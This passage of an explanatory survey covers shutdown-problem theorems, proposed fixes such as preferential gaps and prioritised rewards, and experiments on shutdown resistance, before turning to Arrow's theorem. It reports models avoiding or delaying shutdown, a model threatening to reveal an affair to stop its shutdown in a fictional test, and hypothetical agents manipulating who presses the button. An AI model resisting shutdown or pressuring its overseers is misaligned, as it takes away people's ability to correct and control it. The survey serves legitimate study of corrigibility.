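Thornley gets the same result from six conditions that do not mention utility:

- **Option Set Independence.** The agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is on offer.
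- **Backward Induction.** The agent looks at least one step ahead. It predicts what it would choose or get after each action, and judges the action by that.
- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.** The agent doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it tried to interfere with the button. It may still care a great deal whether somebody presses it.
- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.** If two things are equally good, moving probability from one to the other makes a lottery neither better nor worse.
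- **Transitivity.** If the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
- **Better Chances.** The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

The theorem states that an agent meeting all six conditions will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed over what it expects to happen if the button is pressed. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably choose Cause.

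The proof goes as follows for an agent that would rather keep running:

1. After a press, the agent's life is the same whichever of the three actions it took, except for the action itself. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation makes these lives equally good, and Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries extends this to lotteries over them. The same is true if the button stays unpressed. So in effect there is one lottery for being shut down and one for running.
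2. Transitivity ensures that if the agent prefers running to shutdown after one of the three actions, it does so after all of them.
3. By Better Chances, it prefers a 90% chance of running to a 50% chance, and a 50% chance to a 10% chance.
4. By Backward Induction, these chances are exactly what the agent takes Prevent, Leave and Cause to offer. So it chooses Prevent.

Option Set Independence is a background assumption throughout. Without it, the agent's preference between running and shutdown could depend on which other options are available.

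The theorem fails without Better Chances, though the condition may look too obvious to need stating. An agent that judged gambles only by their best possible result could meet the other five conditions, and it would be indifferent between a 90% and a 50% chance of running. Thorstad disputes only the condition about attempted manipulation, but he restates Better Chances in a weaker form, which requires only that a higher chance of the better option be at least as good. The indifferent agent meets this weaker form too, so the theorem needs Thornley's stricter wording.

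The First Theorem leaves open how often an agent will have a preference about its button, and it assumes that the agent gives up nothing by interfering. The other two theorems address these points.

### The Second Theorem: useful agents have preferences

The Second Theorem needs only Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. If an agent has no preference between X and Y, any option it prefers to one it also prefers to the other, and any option it ranks below one it also ranks below the other.

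To prove the first part, let X+ be something the agent prefers to X. Completeness rules out a gap, so the agent is indifferent between X and Y. X+ is better than X, and X is as good as Y, so by Transitivity X+ is at least as good as Y. If Y were also at least as good as X+, then since X is at least as good as Y, Transitivity would make X at least as good as X+. But the agent prefers X+ to X, so Y is not at least as good as X+, and the agent prefers X+ to Y. The other parts work in the same way.

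Thornley illustrates why this matters for shutdown with an agent whose job is to discover facts. Its life can be short or long, and in either case it can discover between zero and five facts. To be useful, it should prefer finding more facts to fewer, at least between lives of the same length. Otherwise it would choose at random between doing its job well and badly.

If the agent has no preference between a short life with three facts and a long life with three facts, then it must prefer a long life with four facts to that short life, and that short life to a long life with two. So the agent can lack a preference between each short life and at most one long life. With six short lives and six long ones, it can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 pairs.

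An agent that cares only about the number of facts reaches this maximum. It is indifferent when the numbers match, prefers the long life in 15 pairs and the short life in the other 15. An agent that values a longer life as much as half a fact is never indifferent. The maximum share of pairs without a preference falls as a job has more possible levels of success. With 100 levels instead of six, the agent could lack a preference in at most 1% of pairs.

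These figures count pairs, but they do not measure how often an agent would face a choice between them. Thornley also acknowledges that a useful agent need not have such tidy preferences. Still, an agent that distinguishes finely between lives of the same length can rarely be neutral between a short life and a long one. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) compares the balance this would take to a "knife edge". In the car factory example, lobbying stopped only when the rewards balanced exactly.

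The theorems depend mainly on Completeness. Without it, an agent could have a preferential gap between X and Y, preferring X+ to X but having no preference between X+ and Y, just as a person can prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint and have no preference between either of them and pistachio. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality does not require Completeness, though most decision theorists think a rational person's preferences should at least be possible to complete without violating Transitivity or any other rational requirement. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferential gaps between lives of different lengths.

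### The Third Theorem: patient agents will pay

In practice, interfering with a button takes time and computing power that an agent could spend on its job. The Third Theorem suggests that it isn't safe to rely on this to deter an agent that prefers to keep running.

Here Thornley does use numbers, to measure how far the agent achieves its goal at each step. For the fact-finding agent, the number is how many facts it finds. The theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity, Completeness and Pareto Indifference, under which the agent is indifferent between two lives if they have the same numbers at every step and the same time of shutdown.

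The theorem also needs a minimally patient agent. Take a life in which the agent finds 10 facts today and 10 tomorrow. The agent is minimally patient if, in at least one case like this, two things are true:

- It would accept less today for enough more tomorrow. For example, it prefers 5 today and 20 tomorrow.
- It would refuse more today if that cost it enough tomorrow. For example, it would turn down 15 today and none tomorrow.

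In the original life, the agent finds 10 facts today and 10 tomorrow. In another, it finds 10 facts today and somebody shuts it down before tomorrow. By Completeness, the agent prefers the first life, prefers the second, or is indifferent between them.

- If the agent prefers to keep running, then it also prefers 5 today and 20 tomorrow to the life with the shutdown, by Transitivity. It would give up five facts today to avoid being shut down.
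- If it prefers the shutdown, then it also prefers the shutdown to 15 today and none tomorrow. It would give up five facts today to make sure of being shut down.
- If it is indifferent, both are true.

So the agent would give up something to control the button, whatever its attitude to shutdown. How much it would give up depends on how patient it is. Suppose an agent places no value on being shut down, and values a fact it finds one step from now at a fixed fraction of a fact it finds now, a fact two steps from now at that fraction squared, and so on. The table shows how many facts it would give up now for each of three things.

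| Value of a fact one step later | To find 100 more facts in the next step | To find 100 more facts ten steps from now | To prevent a shutdown that would cost it ten steps of 100 facts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | almost none | 11 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 35 | 586 |

The agent in the top row would give up very little work to avoid shutdown, but it is useless for any project that takes ten steps to produce a reward. The agent in the bottom row can carry out such a project, but it would give up nearly six steps' worth of work to keep running. Greater patience makes an agent both better at its job and more willing to give up work to avoid shutdown, so people can't increase one without the other.

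The theorem doesn't show that a patient agent will interfere, because that depends on how much the agent would have to give up to do so. Thornley accepts that deliberately impatient agents are worth considering, and says the question is whether people can ensure that interfering requires a greater sacrifice than the agent would accept. That would be hard to guarantee if the agent could find methods nobody had thought of. The agent's willingness to make sacrifices is also a reason to doubt that training it to dislike interfering would be enough, since a large enough gain might outweigh the dislike.

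### Beyond expected utility

The First Theorem assumes neither Completeness nor the full independence axiom, two standard requirements of expected utility theory. This makes it harder to believe that we could avoid the problem by building agents that don't maximize expected utility, as one might hope from the common summary of this work as the claim that expected-utility maximizers resist shutdown.

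For example, a very cautious agent might square the probability of running before multiplying it by 10. With the same chances as before, it values Prevent at 8.1, Leave at 2.5 and Cause at 0.1. It still chooses Prevent, even though it does not maximize expected utility. However, when the options are themselves gambles, such an agent can violate Better Chances, and then the theorem does not apply to it.

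Soares and colleagues showed in 2015 that a badly chosen shutdown reward creates incentives to interfere. Thornley's theorems also go further by specifying when an agent will act on those incentives. They hold whatever the agent's goal is, and they apply to agents that seek shutdown as well as those that resist it. They also relate the problem to fine discrimination and patience, qualities that make an agent useful.

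However, the theorems cover only part of corrigibility. They don't require an agent to repair its button or to build other agents that obey shutdown commands, where the indifferent agent failed badly.

### The conditions as a checklist

Thornley's search for a safe agent starts from the conditions it might violate. The table shows which theorems rely on each one.

| Condition | First Theorem | Second Theorem | Third Theorem |
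|---|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | yes | yes | yes |
| Transitivity | yes | yes | yes |
| Completeness | | yes | yes |
| Backward Induction | yes | | |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | yes | | |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | yes | | |
| Better Chances | yes | | |
| Pareto Indifference | | | yes |

Thornley quickly sets aside some conditions, such as Backward Induction. An agent that violated it could not think even one step ahead, so it is hard to see how it could be useful. Other conditions, such as Option Set Independence, deserve more attention. According to Thornley, Armstrong's indifferent agents violate it because the correction that makes them indifferent depends on what else they could do.

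An agent could meet every condition and still leave its button alone if it happened to be exactly indifferent in every situation it faced. The Second Theorem makes this unlikely for a useful agent, and nobody could count on it. Thornley's rule is therefore about what people can be sure of, not what every such agent will do.

Violating completeness, though, helps only if the agent's preferential gaps fall between being shut down and carrying on. An agent could have a preferential gap between two careers and still prefer every long life to every short one. Its preferences would be incomplete, so the Second and Third Theorems would not apply, but it could meet all six conditions of the First Theorem and would then choose Prevent every time.

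## Which shutdown premise can be given up

Most of the debate about which condition to give up concerns Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation and Completeness. Some researchers instead change the model, making the agent unsure what people want or replacing the single reward it maximizes.

### Caring about the button

Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation is an odd thing to take for granted, since many people would rather not cheat even when cheating pays.

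Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it if left to itself, but would rather drop it once its owner says so. Thorstad argues that the First Theorem covers only the preferences an agent has when left to itself, because nobody in Thornley's model has asked the agent to stop.

Thorstad therefore adds a step to the model. Before the agent chooses between Prevent, Leave and Cause, a person may ask it to shut down. A request can change the agent's choice in two ways:

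- It changes what the agent believes. A request is a sign of danger, especially if people can also say how worried they are, so an agent that cares about the result may now expect shutdown to be better. It can still meet Thornley's condition, but the theorem then implies that it will help to bring the shutdown about.
- It changes what the agent's options are. Each possible life now contains a request that the agent either respects or defies. An agent that cares about people's wishes will prefer to respect it, even if everything afterwards is the same, so it violates the condition.

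Thornley doubts that training could reliably make an agent averse to interfering. Part of the difficulty is that a trainer has to recognise interference to penalise it. A commenter on the post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* imagines an AI, built to make money for its owner, that persuades the government to pay a monthly stipend to everybody who runs a money-making AI. The stipend earns the owner money but also gives them a reason never to switch the AI off, and it is hard to say whether lobbying for it counts as tampering with the button.

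Thorstad replies that nobody would need to train this aversion unless the agent were already inclined to cause a catastrophe and ignore pleas to stop. Thornley argues only for the much weaker claim that it is hard to build agents that always do what we want. Thorstad uses his dog to illustrate that an agent can fail to do what we want without being a threat to our lives.

Thorstad seems right that the theorem does not by itself predict that an agent will defy an urgent request. But his argument works only for agents that care about people, and operators need the shutdown button most when an agent turns out not to care. A request gives such an agent no reason to stop. A request also cannot change what an agent has already done, and an agent that expects one could try to influence its operators before they make it. Thorstad's own statement of the problem requires that the agent not try to prevent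 requests, so he needs a reason why an agent would want to receive them.

### Being unsure what people want

One reason is that a request contains information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can carry out its plan without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person approve it or switch the robot off.

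Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60.

- If Rob books without asking, the average value is 10.
- If Rob does nothing, the value is 0.
- If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice wants the hotel. She then approves, and the booking is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses, and the value is 0. So asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

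Rob does best by asking, even without a special rule about obedience. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always makes the choice that is best for them, asking is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

This doesn't contradict the First Theorem, even though Rob has complete preferences. The theorem covers cases where interfering changes only the chance that the button is pressed, so running is equally good whether or not the agent interfered. In Rob's case, going ahead is worth 30 if Alice has approved and only 10 if Rob has taken away her chance to refuse. The values differ because Alice has reasons for refusing. If her refusals were random, Rob would never gain by waiting for her decision.

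But the incentive to ask can be very weak. Suppose Rob is more confident, and thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90. Booking outright is then worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Neth points out that Rob may also misunderstand the answer, for example because of a bad phone line. If Rob mishears a fraction e of Alice's answers, asking and then obeying is worth 40.5 × (1 − e) − 0.5 × e, which is less than 40 if he mishears more than about 1.2% of them.

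The person's mistakes have the same effect as mishearing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. They also show that a robot certain of what the person wants will defer only to somebody who never chooses wrongly. Refusing to defer is sensible with a toddler, but a very capable system might judge most adults unreliable too.

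*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases where the person and the machine know different things. In some of these cases, the machine avoids shutdown even though the person is perfectly rational. For example, if the machine has read an email that the person hasn't, it may expect her to refuse a hotel that she would want if she had read it.

Neth also objects that an agent might not value learning at all. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes an agent foreseeably worse off, but the proof assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case sometimes do better by their own standards if they avoid evidence, because evidence can mislead. And no real machine can be sure of updating exactly, because that takes too much computation.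 Neth shows that if an agent has even the slightest doubt that it will update correctly, there is some situation in which it should turn down free information. Such situations may be rare, though, so misheard answers and fallible people seem the bigger problem in practice.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, found a more basic weakness. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general approach behind the off-switch game.) A robot that is unsure what a person wants can still be wrong about what the possibilities are. In Carey's example, there is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error in the robot's description of the person's possible preferences, and the robot doesn't know that this could have happened. In half of the cases with the error, the robot takes an action worth −50 to the person and ignores orders to stop, because according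 to its description the action is good whatever the person wants. This 5% chance lowers the person's expected result by 2.5. The person can gain at most 2 in this game, so the expected result is negative whatever orders they give.

If the programmers hard-wire the robot to obey shutdown orders, the expected result rises to 0.9. But if the robot can avoid reaching the point where the person could stop it, a faulty robot does so, and the expected result is negative again.

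Carey argues that a shutdown button is for cases where everything else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the programmers having got everything else right. This is a strong objection to relying on uncertainty alone. A robot like Rob defers because its programmers included Alice's actual preferences among the possibilities, and failing to include them is one of the mistakes that would make people want a button.

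### Leaving lives of different lengths unranked

Thornley's own proposal gives up Completeness only for lives that end at different times. The agent has no preference between any two such lives, but it has preferences between many pairs that end at the same time. The fact-finding agent, for instance, would prefer three facts to two in a short life and five to four in a long one. It would choose at random between a short life with two facts and a long life with five.

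Thornley has proved that these preferences, together with some other conditions, make an agent neutral about when it shuts down, meaning that it never accepts a worse result to make one shutdown time more likely than another. In a test question from Thornley and his co-workers, a model has to draft a speech for a mayor, and the draft will be scored from 0 to 10. The model can use some of its time to change its chances of shutdown, but a neutral model would not, because doing so makes the draft slightly worse.

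| | Leave shutdown alone | Influence shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 60% | 30% |
| Score if shutdown comes early | 4 | 3 |
| Score if shutdown comes late | 9 | 8 |
| Expected score | 6.0 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximizes its expected score will influence the shutdown, whereas a neutral agent compares 4 with 3 and 9 with 8 and does not influence it.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tried to train agents to have such preferences. Their simplest agents moved around a small grid and collected coins until time ran out. Each grid had a button that delayed the end. The agents played every grid 32 times in a row, and the reward for a coin shrank if the agent kept choosing the same length of game.

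The team used two measures. Neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length, and 1 if it chooses each of two lengths half the time. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. The team tried two standard training methods and tested the agents on grids they had not seen before.

| | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0 and 0 | 0.67 and 0.64 |
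| Reward that shrinks with repetition | 0.75 and 0.77 | 0.74 and 0.74 |

A neutrality of 0.75 roughly corresponds to choosing one length 79% of the time and the other 21%, so these agents still favoured one length. The gain in usefulness surprised the team. The agents with the ordinary reward did better on the grids they had trained on, and the team suspects that acting partly at random kept the other agents from memorising those grids.

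The team also trained a small language model to choose between short and long games. It chose the best short game 564 times in 1,000 and the best long game 436 times, and never chose a worse game of either length. When a question let models influence a human overseer to get a longer game, ordinarily trained models did so 91% of the time and the new ones 47%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that had learned to pick at random between the two options would also do so about 50% of the time.

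A newer version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* has a better test, with 500 questions like the one about the mayor's speech. The team trained two larger language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and measured the probability they assigned to influencing the shutdown.

| | Average probability, before → after training | Share of questions where influencing was the likeliest answer, before → after |
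|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62 → 0.30 | 59% → 1% |
| Llama | 0.42 → 0.23 | 53% → 0% |

Random choice can't explain these results, because both models ended up well below 50%. But a neutral agent would never give up score to influence its shutdown, and the models did so at rates of 0.30 and 0.23. In control questions where influencing the shutdown improved the score at both lengths, a neutral agent would accept, but Llama was still reluctant. So Llama seems to have learned a cruder rule, something like "leave shutdown alone".

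Thorstad objects that agents like these perform much worse than ordinary agents, which the usefulness measure does not capture. In one of the team's grids, the agent can get a coin worth 2 in a short game or a coin worth 4 in a long one. An ordinary agent presses the delay button every time and collects 4. A perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 3, yet both score 1 for usefulness. If the second coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51 instead of 100. The shortfall grows without limit as the second coin's value rises, although with two game lengths it can never be more than half of what the ordinary agent collects.

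The team acknowledges that the average number of coins would be closer to what people normally mean by usefulness, but they don't use it because an agent would have to prefer longer games to do well on it. Thornley argues that, whatever it does, a working agent will face some chance of shutdown at many different times. A neutral agent then acts like an expected-utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it shuts down, and such an agent can be very useful. The team has not yet tested this.

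Thorstad is right that this is a real drawback in any job where an agent ought to ask for more time, but it seems hard to avoid. An agent that reliably seeks more time whenever it could do more good with it is very close to the agent in the First Theorem. Whether the drawback is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown otherwise, a question Thorstad thinks nobody has answered.

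### Whether the gaps survive a series of choices

Suppose an agent prefers option A to a slightly worse version, A−, and has no preference between either of them and B. If it holds A, it may swap it for B and then swap B for A−. Each swap is acceptable to the agent, but it ends up worse off than it started. It can avoid this by choosing a plan in advance and sticking to it, but then it behaves as if it had filled in the gaps in its preferences.

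*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* calls this process "trammelling" and describes how it could affect a shutdown button. In an invented example, an agent expects a 40% chance of running with a poor result, a 20% chance of running with a good one, and a 40% chance that somebody presses the button. It arranges for someone to press the button in half of the poor cases. It also prevents half of the presses that people would have made, and gets good results in those cases instead. The chance of a poor result falls to 20% and the chance of a good one rises to 40%. The chance of a press is still 40%, but the agent's operators no longer decide when shutdown happens.

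Thornley replied in a comment on the post that trammelling can turn a gap into a preference but can't reverse a preference the agent already has. Resisting shutdown uses time or other resources, so it makes the agent do slightly worse no matter when shutdown comes. An agent trained to avoid such losses already prefers not to resist, and no series of choices will reverse that preference.

This seems a good answer to the worry that an agent would block its button, as long as blocking always uses up some resources. It seems to work less well for the example with the poor and good results, where the agent does better in the lives where nobody presses the button, and just as well in the others if the scheme uses up no resources. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* defines a neutral agent as one that picks an option that is better for one length of life and no worse for any other, so it would go along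 with the scheme. Armstrong's indifferent agent failed in much the same way when it built an arm to press the button whenever its coin landed tails. An agent could do this only if it could predict how well things were going and control who pressed the button and when, which today's agents can rarely do.

### Replacing the single reward

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for both of these changes, uncertainty and unranked options, and for a third, non-Archimedean utilities. These let some things matter so much more than others that no amount of the lesser thing can make up for a loss of the greater. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, bases a design on this kind of priority.

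Nayebi first proves a no-go theorem about agents that maximize the total of a single stream of rewards, in which later rewards count for less. No single reward function makes such an agent meet all five criteria from Soares and colleagues in every world with the following three features. The agent can shut itself down, after which it receives 0 forever. It can tamper with its reward, after which every step gives more than twice the reward possible at any step without tampering. Some outcomes are catastrophes for people but still give the agent a small positive reward. For example, if a step gives at most 1 without tampering and every step after tampering gives 2.1, an agent that gives enough weight to future rewards will tamper, and it will never choose to shut down for 0.

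The theorem assumes much of the failure, since its premises give the reward the wrong sign for catastrophes and let the agent rewrite that reward. Holtman's agent does not contradict the theorem, because it meets all five criteria only in a world where nothing can break its safety mechanism.

Nayebi's remedy is to give the agent five separate rewards in strict order of priority:

1. waiting for the person's decision
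2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding effects that it can't undo
5. doing its task.

In the version for a single decision, the strict order comes from adding up the rewards with very different weights. If the task reward is between −1 and 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are enough in the most favourable case. Acting without waiting then lowers the agent's total by 14 points, while the task can change it by at most 2.

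The weighted sum is itself a single number, so an agent that maximizes a single number can still be corrigible. The no-go theorem holds because its number includes nothing about deferring to people or protecting the switch, and because the agent can change it. In Thornley's terms, Nayebi's agent cares whether it has interfered, so the remedy gives up Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Another worry is that a large enough gain might outweigh a trained dislike of interfering. The weights prevent this, but only because the task reward has an upper limit.

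The weights don't resolve Thornley's doubt about training. Nayebi proves that if the agent learns its rewards with small errors and plans almost perfectly, the chance of a violation stays small. The proof doesn't show that the errors will be small in unfamiliar situations, which Nayebi regards as an ordinary machine learning problem. It could be a hard one, because the agent would have to learn what counts as keeping the switch working, and that can be unclear, as in the case of the government stipend.

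Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent that attackers may have altered arbitrarily will ever violate the criteria, although people can check its behaviour over a fixed number of steps. A second result shows that a corrigible agent may still do harm. To guarantee that people benefit on the whole, Nayebi has to assume an overseer who switches the agent off whenever continuing looks worse than stopping.

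### How trained systems behave

In the best-known experiment on shutdown, Schlatter and colleagues (2026; first results 2025) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that continuing would lead to their shutdown. As Thorstad reports, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of cases. Instructing the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling them that this instruction took priority over every other reduced Grok 4's rate to 2% as well.

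In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested whether unclear instructions caused models to resist shutdown. The resistance disappeared when they told three leading models explicitly how to let the shutdown happen. It also disappeared when they said the shutdown was happening because a more capable system would replace the model.

These results fit Thorstad's argument fairly well. The most capable models acted as if they preferred to finish their task when nobody had asked them to stop, but they almost always complied with a clear request. However, the experiment used a single task and little depended on finishing it, so it provides little evidence of how an agent would behave when the stakes are high for it.

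The newest large test, from Biyani and colleagues, covers a much wider range of software tasks and lets the agent check whether a shutdown request is genuine. Average rates of non-compliance were low, but models differed widely. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 failed to comply in at most 0.3% of cases on any set of tasks, while Qwen 3.8 27B failed in 11.7% of cases on one set. When agents could not check the request, the rates on that set rose to 23% for Fable 5 and 47.5% for Qwen.

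Some of this resistance is caution that people would want. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown requests in files the agents were reading, where the right response was to carry on. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, Grok 4.6 for 15, Fable 5 for one, and Qwen for none. This complicates Thorstad's idea that a request is evidence, because an agent must first work out whether it comes from somebody whose wishes matter.

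Doubt about the sender explains only some failures to comply. In recorded sessions with real developers, 61% of failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Agents that gave a reason often said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a request and then put off the shutdown because it had not yet submitted its work.

The shutdown theorems establish only what follows if an agent meets certain conditions, so none of these experiments could refute them. A model that shuts down on request may violate one of the conditions, prefer to comply, or have no means of interfering. A model that keeps going may have misunderstood the request. A test can show whether a particular model meets the conditions, but few tests are designed for that.

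The questions about whether a model would accept a loss to influence its shutdown come closest. An agent that cared only about its expected score would have done so every time. Before the special training, Qwen3-8B was most likely to choose this answer on 59% of the questions, and Llama on 53%. So these small models did not reliably maximize the score, and a theorem about agents with consistent preferences predicts little about what they will do. More capable models may be more consistent, but that needs testing too.

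Tests of compliance also reveal little about prevention, which the First Theorem predicts for an agent that would rather keep running. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that talked its operators out of ever making a request would have a perfect record in their experiments. There is a little evidence that models can act this way. In Anthropic's fictional office scenario, Claude 4 learned from emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

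Biyani and colleagues also tested only goals given in the agents' instructions, not goals the agents might have picked up in training. Models may behave differently if they recognise a test. Two other models judged transcripts of the shutdown exchanges. They gave an average probability of 95% or more that transcripts from the two standard sets of software tasks were tests, and 79% for those from the developer sessions.

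## Arrow's theorem and the information it leaves out

The shutdown theorems concern the preferences of a single agent. Arrow's theorem concerns several people who need one ranking between them.

Suppose three people have to choose between three options. Ann ranks them ABC, with A best and C worst. Bob ranks them BCA, and Cat ranks them CAB. If they vote on each pair, A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A, each by two votes to one. Whichever option they pick, two of the three would rather have a different one.

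The Marquis de Condorcet described this cycle in 1785. Whoever decides the order of the votes can use it to choose the winner. If A faces B first and the winner faces C, C wins. Starting with B against C makes A the winner, and starting with C against A makes B the winner.

For a long time people looked for something better by studying one voting method after another. Arrow started from the other end, by listing conditions that a method should meet and asking which methods meet them. In Arrow's model, a rule takes everybody's ranking, with ties allowed, and returns one group ranking. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, the conditions are:

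- **Any rankings allowed.** The rule gives a result for every combination of individual rankings. Three people can rank three options in 2,197 combinations, counting ties.
- **Transitive group ranking.** The result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Unanimity.** If everybody prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank A and B.
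- **No dictator.** There is nobody whose strict preferences the group ranking follows every time, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions if there are at least three options and at least two people. Voting on each pair fails only because it can produce cycles, and copying Ann's ranking fails only because it makes Ann a dictator.

Arrow had a reason for each condition, though the reasons for independence are weaker than the others. People often have to choose a rule before they know one another's tastes, so the rule should work for any tastes. Without a transitive ranking, the final choice can depend on the order in which people consider the options. Arrow thought that only "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want" could object to unanimity.

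### Why no rule works

The usual proof relies on decisive coalitions. A coalition is decisive if, whenever all its members prefer one option to another, the group ranking does too, whatever everyone else thinks. By unanimity, the whole group is decisive. The proof shows that every decisive coalition of two or more people contains a smaller decisive coalition. *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) gives a short two-step version.

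Suppose a coalition can get A ranked above B even when everybody outside it prefers B to A. Then the coalition is decisive for every pair of options, meaning that the group ranks one option above another whenever all the coalition's members do. Let the members all rank A first, B second and C third, while the outsiders put B first and rank A and C however they like. The group ranks A above B by assumption, and B above C by unanimity, since everybody prefers B to C. The group ranking is transitive, so A is above C. By independence, the group's ranking of A and C depends only on how people rank those two options, and the outsiders could have ranked them either way. So the coalition can always get A above C. Similar arguments cover the other pairs.

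**Power shrinks.** Take a decisive coalition and split it into two parts, the Reds and the Whites. Let the Reds rank ABC, the Whites BCA, and everybody outside the coalition CAB, as in Condorcet's cycle. The Reds and Whites all prefer B to C, so the group ranking puts B above C. There are two possibilities for A:

- If A is above C, the Reds got their way although everybody else prefers C to A. So the Reds are decisive.
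- If A is not above C, then B, which is above C, must also be above A. Only the Whites prefer B to A, so the Whites are decisive.

Either way, a smaller coalition is decisive, and one can split that coalition in turn. The number of people is finite, so the process ends with one decisive person, who is a dictator.

Independence does most of the work here. It lets a result about one set of rankings carry over to every other set in which people feel the same way about that pair. D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, shows how much it excludes. If three people rank three options without ties, there are 216 combinations of rankings and more than 10<sup>168</sup> rules that turn each combination into a group ranking. Adding unanimity and independence leaves only eight candidates to check:

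- three dictatorships
- majority voting on each pair
- "minority voting", in which the smaller side wins each pair
- three rules that go against one particular person unless everybody agrees.

All of these rules except the dictatorships produce a cycle for some set of rankings. Condorcet's example rules out both majority and minority voting. For the rule that always goes against Ann, suppose Ann ranks CBA, Bob BCA and Cat CAB. The rule puts A above B and B above C, because Ann ranks each pair the other way and Bob and Cat don't both agree with her. But all three prefer C to A, so the rule also puts C above A. D'Antoni proves that such a set of rankings exists for every non-dictatorial rule and any larger number of people. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) extends the proof to rankings with ties.

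In 1969 the economist Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's other conditions can all be met if only strict preferences have to be transitive and ties do not. One such rule puts A above B only if everybody prefers A, and otherwise declares a tie. It declares a three-way tie in Condorcet's example, and it would declare ties in almost any real dispute. Loosening transitivity in this way does little to escape Arrow's result, because Allan Gibbard proved that every rule of this kind replaces the dictator with an oligarchy, a set of people who get their way when they agree and each of whom can veto any strict ranking.

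### What independence costs

The Borda count gives points for each place in a person's ranking. With three options, a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. Suppose three people rank the options ABC and two rank them BCA. The two then move C to last place, so their ranking becomes BAC.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rank ABC, two rank BCA | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Three rank ABC, two rank BAC | 8 | 7 | 0 |

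B wins at first and A wins afterwards, although no voter has changed how they rank A against B. Independence therefore rules out the Borda count.

But the two people did change where they ranked C. At first they put it between B and A, which suggests they thought A was a lot worse than B. Later they put A just behind B. The Borda count treats C's position as a sign of how strongly they prefer B to A, but independence requires a rule to ignore it.

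The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Arrow impossibility theorem* explains that independence also prevents a rule from using the fact that each person's ranking is consistent. For example, suppose two people have the inconsistent preferences A over B, B over C and C over A, and a third prefers the reverse in every case. The votes on each pair are two to one, as they are for Ann, Bob and Cat, so someone who sees only these counts can't tell whether the three people have consistent rankings. A weaker condition avoids the impossibility by letting a rule also consider how many options each person places between A and B.

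The main reason to still want independence is that people can exploit rules that violate it. Suppose the two people in the example honestly rank BAC, so A would win by 8 to 7. If they pretend to rank BCA, B wins by 7 to 6. Borda reportedly replied that his method was for honest people. Another reason is that the number of options ranked between A and B is a crude measure of how strongly someone prefers one to the other, because it depends on which options happen to be on the list.

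Arrow's own arguments for independence are less convincing. He argued that if a candidate dies after the vote, the choice between the survivors should not depend on what people felt about the dead candidate. But nobody's preferences change in this example, whereas independence compares cases in which preferences differ. Arrow later argued that nobody can observe preferences about options that aren't available. Gerry Mackie, a political scientist, objects that independence excludes far more than preferences about unavailable options. In the American presidential election of 2000, it would be reasonable to ignore what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln when comparing Al Gore with George W. Bush. But independence also requires ignoring what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

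### Sen's diagnosis

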